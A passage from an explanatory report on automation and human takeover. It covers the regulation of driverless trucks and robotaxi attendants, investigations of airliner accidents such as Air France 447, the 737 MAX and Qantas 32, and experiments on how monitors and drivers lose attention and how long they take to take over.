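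Aurora used results from the first waiver to support its request for a five-year exemption. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), thirty-four trucks drove more than 500,000 miles with the lights fitted, and Aurora reported no faults and no collisions while the trucks were stopped with the lights on. But the lights flashed for less than ten hours in total. Drivers rarely hit a stopped truck in any ten-hour period, whatever warning it displays, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence that the lights prevent them.

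The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, campaigned against the exemption. According to Land Line, it told members that the companies wanted "to remove human operators from trucks". It also argued that the tests covered too few kinds of weather, light and road. FMCSA had received nearly 300 comments by early May.

FMCSA granted the exemption anyway, from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the conditions. The lights need a backup power supply and must come on within five minutes. Companies must send FMCSA annual reports and tell it within five days about certain crashes involving stopped trucks. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Other companies can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet the same terms.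 *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that driverless trucking companies welcomed the decision.

On a straight road, the lights are probably at least as good as triangles. They can start at once, don't blow over and don't require a driver to walk beside fast traffic. The objection is stronger for bends and hills, where lights on the cab can't warn people who can't yet see the truck. The crash reports may eventually show how much this matters, if enough trucks stop in such places.

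Aurora has also started to remove the observers. In July 2026 it introduced a second generation of trucks, built by another manufacturer, International, that can run without them. *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported that Aurora had ten driverless routes across the southern United States, but that PACCAR and Volvo had not yet approved trips without observers in their trucks.

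Aurora's fleet is still small. It had 109 heavy trucks when it applied for the exemption and expected more than 200 by the end of 2026. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's driverless trucks had covered about 440,000 miles by June and that the freight company Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Roush, which installs the equipment, aims to be equipping 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

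Interiano told Markey that Aurora had retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences and used to ride in its trucks, to work from its offices as remote assistants.

### Sending an attendant only when needed

An attendant in every robotaxi would cancel out the main saving from automation, as a licensed monitor would. A train attendant costs far less per passenger because a train carries so many people. Taxi companies therefore have a strong reason to send attendants only on trips that need them.

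Waymo provides about 51,000 rides a day in California. If each lasts 20 minutes, attendants on every ride would work 17,000 hours a day, not counting the time between rides. If only one ride in a hundred needs an attendant, for 40 minutes including the time to reach the passenger, attendants would work 340 hours a day, or about 43 eight-hour shifts. These assumptions could be quite wrong and the difference would still be very large.

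Sending attendants on request works best for needs that passengers know about in advance. Someone who uses a wheelchair can request help when booking, as Waymo's customers can already do by choosing an accessible car with a driver. But disabled passengers may get slower service than other passengers if few attendants are nearby. Regulators could check for this by requiring companies to publish waiting times for both groups.

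Passengers would not book an attendant in advance for problems like falling asleep or leaving a door open, so a company could keep a few attendants in each busy district to respond, much as Copenhagen's stewards move around the metro. The attendants could wake most sleeping passengers without a fire crew. But if a passenger might have stopped breathing, the remote assistant should still call an ambulance immediately.

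On-call staff can't help when many people must get out at once and can't easily do so by themselves. US airlines must carry roughly one flight attendant for every 50 seats, and aircraft makers must show that a full cabin can be emptied within 90 seconds using half the exits. When a Japan Airlines jet caught fire after a collision on a Tokyo runway in January 2024, the announcement system failed, but the crew used megaphones and shouted instructions, and got all 379 people on board out alive. Passengers in a stopped taxi can usually get out by themselves, so the case for an attendant is much weaker there than on an aircraft or a crowded train in a tunnel.

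Taxi companies may underinvest in on-call attendants as long as 911 calls are free. Cities could charge them for calls about passengers who turn out to be healthy and asleep, as many already charge for repeated false burglar alarms. The charge would have to be low enough that a remote assistant never hesitates to call about someone who may be dying.

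## Can pilots take over when automation fails? Evidence from accidents

An attendant can look after passengers once a vehicle has stopped, but an airliner whose automation fails at 35,000 feet needs somebody to fly it. The debate over whether to keep a qualified operator on board is mainly about whether a person can take over at short notice. Airliner accidents offer the most detailed evidence, because airliners carry recorders and public agencies can spend years investigating a single accident. Some crews lost control of aircraft that were almost undamaged, while others safely brought down aircraft with no engine power or with holes through a wing.

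### Airbus control laws

The angle at which a wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, has to be fairly small. If it gets too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, lift falls and the aircraft sinks. This is a stall. Full engine power doesn't necessarily prevent it, so the pilot has to lower the nose.

Airbus designed the control laws of its fly-by-wire aircraft partly to keep pilots out of a stall. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency (BEA), describes three main laws on the Airbus A330.

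| Control law | What the sidestick does | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over, and how fast it rolls | Limits on pitch, bank, structural load, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | Works as in normal law for pitch; in some versions it moves the roll surfaces directly | Limit on structural load, and reduced speed protections in some versions; a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack limit |
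| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | None, but the stall warning still works |

A pilot who holds the stick fully back will not stall the aircraft in normal law, but can stall it within seconds in alternate law. In cruise, the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

The A330 drops to alternate law when its computers reject the data they need. Three forward-facing tubes (Pitot probes) measure airspeed, and the computers normally use the middle reading. If one reading differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, or if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the aircraft switches to alternate law.

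The crew learns that protections are lost from a message on the cockpit's central screen. Amber crosses also appear on each pilot's main display, sometimes with a red flag beside the speed scale. But the message is the same for every version of alternate law, so the crew can't tell from it which protections remain. They also have to remember that the aircraft can now stall.

### Air France 447, minute by minute

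Air France flight 447, an A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It had three pilots so that they could take turns resting. At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the other co-pilot, who was monitoring, had 6,547. They were in cloud near the equator with the autopilot on, and at 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

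Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with an alarm and the control law changed to alternate. Automatic thrust control disconnected a few seconds later. The aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right, and the pilot flying said "I have the controls" and moved his sidestick left and back. He overcorrected the roll from side to side, and within ten seconds he had raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. The speed shown on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said, "we've lost the speeds".

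The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The monitoring pilot noticed and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. The left speed display recovered at 2:10:36, after 29 seconds, and showed 223 knots.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft probably began to shake, as aircraft do near a stall, and it reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays agreed again. The original fault had cleared within about a minute, but the aircraft was now stalling.

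At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. When the captain returned five seconds later, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning now stopped because the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings, which the warning depends on, as invalid. Airbus had chosen this logic to prevent false alarms. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he responded by wrongly pulling back, which silenced it.

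None of the three pilots said that the aircraft was stalling. Shortly after 2:13:32, as the aircraft approached 10,000 feet, the two co-pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time. Warnings about the approaching surface began at 2:14:17. The recording ended at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. At that point the nose was 16 degrees up and the aircraft was descending at almost 11,000 feet per minute.

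### What the investigators found

BEA and Airbus simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. This suggests that for most of the first minute, the pilot needed to do little more than keep the wings roughly level.

The investigators thought the pilot's first nose-up input was so violent largely because a sudden alarm had startled him during a quiet part of the flight. He had also been worrying about the weather for some time and had wanted to climb above the cloud. The blocked probes made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have thought he needed to regain height.

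They were less sure why he kept pulling. He may have been following the flight director's steering bars, believing they would keep him level. Before the fault, the bars had guided the pilot to hold a constant altitude, but they vanished and came back several times as the speed readings changed. When they came back, they guided him to hold a rate of climb, at one point 6,000 feet per minute and later 1,400. Small text at the top of the display showed the change, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.

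Investigators use the term "mode confusion" when pilots believe the automation is in one mode but it is in another. Asiana Airlines flight 214 is an example. In July 2013 the pilots of this Boeing 777 were approaching San Francisco in good weather and expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed. The pilot flying had unintentionally put it into a mode that left the engines at idle. Nothing had broken, so no failure warning prompted the pilots to take over. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the tail hit a sea wall. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had managed the descent badly, and also criticised Boeing's documentation and the airline's training for explaining the system poorly.

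On Air France 447, the pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed" and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learned in training to associate shaking with both a stall and excessive speed, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

BEA also found faults in the cockpit design and in pilot training. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but the screen showed only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the co-pilots had practised it only at low altitude, in a scenario without this stream of messages. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

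Popular accounts of the accident often differ from these findings. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) places the crash in an Atlantic storm in a photo caption. The route had storm clouds, but the turbulence was light and the weather was normal for the season. The article also mentions experts' concern that co-pilots hesitate to contradict their superiors. On this flight, the more experienced co-pilot was monitoring, and he did tell his colleague to descend, but his instructions were vague and the pilot flying never explained what he was trying to do.

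The recorder shows that the pilot pushed the nose down several times, though not for long enough. The common claim that he held his stick back all the way to the sea is therefore wrong. The captain went to rest at a time that was usual at the airline, so leaving was not a neglect of duty, but the investigators criticised him for not giving clear instructions about the weather ahead or about which co-pilot was in charge.

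### Other crews with blocked probes

The report also examined 13 earlier flights on which A330s or similar A340s temporarily lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept control. The planes' altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents.

None of these crews appears to have used the official procedure, so it does not explain their success. Nine of the 13 flights had stall warnings, and crews who met this fault often thought the warning was false. They mostly kept the nose where it was or descended gently, and waited for the readings to return.

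A fourteenth flight, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, came closer to disaster. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go. They then pushed down hard in response to the stall warnings. Over four minutes, the people on board felt from twice their normal weight to slightly less than weightless, but the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

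BEA set up a group of pilots and human-factors specialists to consider whether another crew would have behaved like the pilots of Air France 447. The group thought that any crew would have been surprised, and that others might well ignore a brief stall warning. Other crews also commonly failed to use the procedure, but none kept pulling up as this pilot did. The accident therefore seems to have combined common weaknesses with one much rarer response.

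Blocked sensors had also caused crashes of aircraft without Airbus control laws. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 forgot to switch on the probe heating. Ice made their speed appear far too high, so they raised the nose. When the stall warning shook the control column, they took it for a sign of excessive speed. The aircraft stalled at about 24,800 feet and hit the ground about 80 seconds after it began to fall. In 1996 a probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 was blocked, probably by an insect nest. The autopilot responded to the falsely high speed reading by raising the nose. The pilots took over too late, and all 189 people on board died. Automation can therefore make this fault worse before anyone knows about it.

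### The French court cases

French accident investigators do not assign legal blame, so the courts had to decide whether Air France and Airbus were guilty of a crime. The case against Air France concerned its training, while Airbus was accused of underestimating the danger of iced probes and not warning airlines adequately.

In 2019, investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, but a trial began in 2022. In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made some imprudent errors but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

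On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. DW reported that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The court rejected the defence's argument that only the pilots' faults had caused the accident. It found that Air France's failure to train its pilots properly had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths.

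Airbus (2026) announced an appeal the same day and said the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions. Air France also said it would appeal. The case would then go to the Cour de Cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not rehear the evidence.

The appeal court's judgment concerns the companies' legal responsibility and does not contradict the investigators' account of what the pilots did. Both the court and the investigators identified poor training as part of the explanation.

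### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, a single faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly, rather than switch off and leave the pilots to fly. The pilots had to work out what was happening while trying to keep the nose up.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack appeared too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail for up to about nine seconds to lower the nose. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could reverse the tail movement with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS would start again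 if the sensor reading was still high.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column, and other alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS, an automated system that Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

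The previous evening, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and reached their destination. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat helped them. But their written report left out important details, including the continuous stall warning, so the next crew had little idea what to expect.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told pilots how to respond, and the crew cut the power to the motor. But they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the manual wheel far enough. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

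In September 2019 the NTSB reported on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it at once. US certification guidance allowed that assumption. Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but without the shaking control column and other alerts that a faulty sensor would also cause. The NTSB found that the crews in both accidents had not reacted as Boeing assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots' reactions.

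A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing expected pilots to respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

BEA had made a similar criticism seven years before the NTSB. The A330's safety assessment had also classified a loss of airspeed readings as "major", on the assumption that pilots would control the aircraft and quickly diagnose the problem. Both designs relied on pilots as part of the safety system, but the engineers had not properly tested the level of performance they assumed.

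The 737 MAX accidents are therefore evidence against relying on pilots as an untested backup, but they give little support for removing pilots. The automation caused the emergency, and the only crew that survived it did so by switching off part of the automation. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with a revised MCAS that compared both sensors, could activate only once for each high reading, and could no longer overpower a pilot who pulled back on the control column.

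### Dives that the flight computers commanded

An aircraft's protections can also act when nothing is wrong with its flight path. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of the three units that supply air and motion data began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain flew by hand. About two minutes later the nose dropped sharply.

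To guard against false spikes in the angle of attack readings, the flight control computers ignored a spike and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers could accept a second spike at the end of that period. The computers then treated the aircraft as close to a stall and commanded the nose down.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick and reported that this seemed to have no effect at first. The aircraft lost more than 600 feet, then about 400 in a second dive less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The pilots could not rule out another dive, but they landed at a remote airfield about 50 minutes after the first one.

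The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and A340s. Airbus changed the software to prevent a repeat. No pilot could have prevented the first dive, but the crew were essential to landing the aircraft afterwards.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the loss of altitude was brief, but at least 15 people needed hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Tampa.

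Airbus traced the event to a computer that controls the elevators, which raise and lower the aircraft's nose, and the ailerons, which roll it. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer when it ran a recent version of the software. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to fix about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service, and European regulators required the fix before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Engineers could fix most of them in a few hours by reloading the earlier software, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

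Because so many aircraft share the same software, one defect can affect thousands of them at once, while a pilot's mistake usually affects one flight. But the manufacturer could also correct the software on most of the fleet over a weekend, and pilots' habits can't be changed that quickly.

### US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32

US Airways flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet on 15 January 2009, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took over from the first officer, who had been flying the climb, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

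Sullenberger and his co-pilot had less time than the crew of Air France 447, but their problem was much easier to recognise. They saw the birds and felt the engines run down, and their speed and altitude displays still worked. They were already busy with the climb, while the Air France crew had been sitting through a long cruise.

The protections also worked, partly because Sullenberger quickly started a small generator in the tail, which helped keep the aircraft in normal law. Close to the water, he was flying more slowly than he intended and pulled the stick fully back, but the control law prevented a stall. It also limited how far he could raise the nose, which may have made the landing a little harder.

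The NTSB later had pilots try the flight in a simulator. Those who turned back immediately after the bird strike could reach LaGuardia. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing what to do, the attempt to reach a runway failed. Half a minute is a more realistic allowance for a surprised crew than the few seconds Boeing assumed for MCAS, though the pilots of flight 1549 faced a much harder decision.

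The crew of Qantas flight 32 had far more time to respond, even though their aircraft was much more badly damaged. On 4 November 2010, an engine on this Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing and cut fuel lines, hydraulic pipes and hundreds of wires. The flight controls switched to alternate law, and dozens of warning messages appeared.

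Five pilots were in the cockpit, because one captain was checking another and a third was supervising the check. The aircraft could still hold its height, and the autopilot worked. The crew circled near Singapore for about 50 minutes while they went through the messages. They calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare, tested how the aircraft handled at low speed, and landed just under two hours after take-off. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

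| Flight | Time from failure to landing or impact | What the pilots could tell about the problem | State of the protections | Pilots in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 4 minutes 23 seconds | False speeds for up to about a minute; no message naming the fault | Partly lost | Two, then three |
| Lion Air 610 | About 11 minutes | Conflicting alerts; no description of MCAS in the manuals | Software pushing the nose down | Two |
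| Qantas 72 | About 50 minutes | Many alerts; cause unclear | Activated by false data | Two, then three |
| US Airways 1549 | About 3½ minutes | Obvious loss of both engines | Working | Two |
| Qantas 32 | Nearly two hours | Dozens of alerts, with time to work through them | Partly lost | Five |

Time clearly helped the Qantas 32 crew, but the Lion Air crew had three times as long as Sullenberger and still crashed. When a crew has only a few minutes, accurate information seems to matter more than extra time. Pilots with false readings or conflicting alerts have to find out what is wrong while trying to fly, before they can start to solve it.

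Extra pilots helped on Qantas 32 and on the Lion Air flight that landed safely. They are less useful when they arrive during an emergency. The captain of Air France 447 returned after a minute and a half to find two colleagues who could not explain what had happened, and the stall warning stopped almost as soon as he came in. This counts against leaving one pilot alone in cruise, as the pilots' unions argue, because the resting pilot would have the same difficulty.

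Automated protections kept Sullenberger's plane from stalling, and the crew of Qantas 32 landed safely after losing some of theirs. Pilots are probably in more danger when the protections change and they don't understand what they have lost.

### What case reports leave out

These flights differ in too many ways for anyone to measure how much each factor contributed. Investigators can often say to the second what a pilot did and what the displays showed, but they can't test whether a different crew would have done better in the same aircraft. They also know how the flight ended when they judge the crew's decisions, so an action might seem reckless to them after a crash when it would have seemed resourceful after a safe landing.

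Agencies also investigate almost every airliner crash but very few uneventful takeovers. If an autopilot disconnects in turbulence and the pilot flies by hand for ten minutes, there may be no report. When crews do report an incident, their account may be brief, and the cockpit voice recording is usually gone by the time anyone reads the report.

The study of blocked probes is unusual because it includes crews who coped. Counting the TAM flight, 14 crews kept control and one did not. The true failure rate was probably lower than one in 15, because the crash was certain to enter the record, while BEA knew of other incidents it could not study for lack of data. That rate also applies only to this fault, which cleared by itself if the pilots left the aircraft more or less alone.

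Nobody has a similar set of successful cases for MCAS. Two of the three crews who faced a faulty sensor crashed, and three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots in general would have coped. In experiments, researchers can give many people the same failure and count how many respond in time, although the participants know they are not in danger.

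## Can people who only monitor take over in time? Evidence from experiments and road crashes

Bainbridge argued in 1983, drawing mostly on industrial plants, that people who only supervise automation lose attention, understanding and skill. Experiments since then have measured these effects and how much an early warning can offset them.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that its radar operators were missing submarines late in their patrols, so it asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out how long a person could watch a screen effectively. Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a blank dial with a pointer that moved one step a second, and told them to press a key whenever it jumped two steps. The pointer jumped about 24 times an hour for two hours. The volunteers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about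 26% in the second, and their performance then roughly levelled off.

These experiments are the basis for Bainbridge's claim that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour. The claim seems a little strong, because the volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they had a jump to catch every two or three minutes, while a safety monitor in a good automated car might wait weeks for a problem.

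Rare failures are harder to catch. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several simulated flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People whose system was consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People monitored the engines well when that was their only task.

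That last result offers only limited reassurance about safety monitors. They have only one job, but people with nothing to do tend to find a second task, as Google's employees did with their phones and laptops.

### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects a person's understanding. Some participants made every navigation decision themselves, some chose with advice from an expert system (a program that recommends choices using stored rules), and some only watched the program choose. Then the program failed, and they had to carry on alone.

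People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had seen the same information as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out answers to passively receiving them. People who had shared the decisions with the program kept a better understanding, which supports Mindell's preference for automation that keeps the person involved.

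The experiment concerned decisions about routes, so it provides little evidence about how many seconds a driver needs in an emergency. But it suggests that telling people to pay attention may not be enough, because somebody can watch a screen conscientiously and still not do the thinking that would prepare them to take over.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. They flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different parts of the automation switched off.

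The 16 pilots were rusty at flying by hand but made few errors that mattered, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During aborted landings flown by hand, they missed 12 of 32 target speeds with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. This may be because partial automation can be harder to manage than none.

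The pilots' mental skills had declined much more. Without the navigation computer, the pilots had to track their own position and remember what came next. Only one of the 16 made no significant errors. Four never set the course for the final approach, although it was printed on the chart. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Casner and colleagues then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

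| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew off target or triggered the stall warning | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading display wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed displays wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, but pilots struggled to work out what the fault was and what to do about it. Simple inattention therefore doesn't explain these results. In the airspeed case, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, unlike the pilot of Air France 447. But half of the 16 set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

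About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 pilots, and they don't show whether daydreaming while the automation is on erodes skill or weaker pilots daydream more.

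The experiment was also harder than a real flight in one respect. The other pilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had instructions not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions, although doing so is a large part of a real second pilot's job.

A larger study had less favorable results for pilots' hand-flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand, and compared short-haul with long-haul crews and captains with first officers, who differ in how much practice they get. Accuracy differed significantly between the groups, and the study attributes the erosion of fine control to cockpit automation. The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being 300 feet off altitude, while the larger study measured how closely pilots held the path.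 Pilots' flying may become less precise well before it becomes unsafe.

### Emergencies that arrive unannounced

Airline pilots must practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether that matters. They gave 18 active 747 pilots emergencies from standard training, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off, first as the pilots had rehearsed them and then in unfamiliar forms.

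All 18 pilots responded correctly to familiar versions of the emergencies, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation was that in routine drills the instructor tells pilots beforehand which emergency they will face, so they never practise recognising one.

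This helps to explain why the Air France co-pilots did not recognise unreliable airspeed even though they had trained for it. It also suggests that simulator check results overstate how well a pilot would handle a surprise. Drivers of automated cars generally have no such training.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most research on drivers measures takeover time, the time from when the car asks for help or a hazard appears until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but individual conditions averaged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

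The slowest figure came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on both how quickly drivers can take over and how urgent they think the situation is. This table shows how average takeover time differed between two conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
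| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover in the experiment, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert with sound, against a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each. The improvement on a second attempt makes the overall average hard to apply to real roads, because an experiment may include several takeovers in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car may drive for months before the first one. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and almost all the rest used simulators.

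Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean to take over, and that collisions come from those outliers. They added that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

A driver can grab the wheel in two or three seconds because the movement is simple and an alert signals when to make it. Understanding what is happening on the road and deciding what to do take longer. The driver has to find the other vehicles, judge their speeds, check the mirrors, work out why the car issued the alert and choose between braking and changing lanes. Someone who has been driving all along already knows most of what is happening around the car and only needs to keep up with changes.

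In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover before their steering settled. That is more than ten times as long as the average driver takes to touch the controls. Unsteady steering isn't necessarily dangerous, since a driver on an empty road will usually be fine.

Drivers given more time take over more slowly but generally better. Liang (2025) suggests that the car should estimate how long its driver will need and add a safety buffer, because a fixed allowance will be too short for some people and needlessly long for others. This looks sensible, but it requires the car to infer the driver's state from outward signs, and Liang says the approach needs further investigation.

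### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In three test-track experiments, Trent Victor and colleagues studied whether 106 drivers would step in when a very reliable driver-assistance system failed to act (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). After 30 minutes of smooth driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the test car did not respond.

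The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation (Ljung Aust, 2020), also reports that 21 drivers crashed and 55 did not.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. Half an hour of faultless driving had apparently influenced them more than the instructions had. The obstacles were soft and the drivers knew they were on a test track, so some may have waited longer to act than they would on a motorway. But this seems unlikely to explain the behaviour of all 21, and real owners experience months of faultless driving rather than 30 minutes.

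The best evidence on the other side is Linda Pipkorn's doctoral research at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022). On a test track and on public roads, Pipkorn used cars that seemed to drive themselves but had a hidden human driver. Participants did not have to supervise, and none crashed when the car issued a takeover request before the same kind of obstacle appeared.

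On this evidence, a clear handover can work better than constant supervision. A driver who hears the alert knows that they are now responsible for driving, while a supervising driver has to judge whether the car is about to make a mistake. Pipkorn also found no sign of the severe delays reported in simulator studies, and argued that simulators may exaggerate these delays because people take more risks in them and don't get the feel of a real car.

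For up to 15 seconds after the takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they would in ordinary driving, partly because they were looking at the instruments and searching for controls. The result also applies only when the system detects in advance that it needs help, not when it misinterprets the scene without detecting the error.

Supervised systems still look worse than manual driving in more recent work. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers made their first useful manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when using hands-off assistance than when driving manually. In manual driving, most acted before the hazard had fully developed.

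### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

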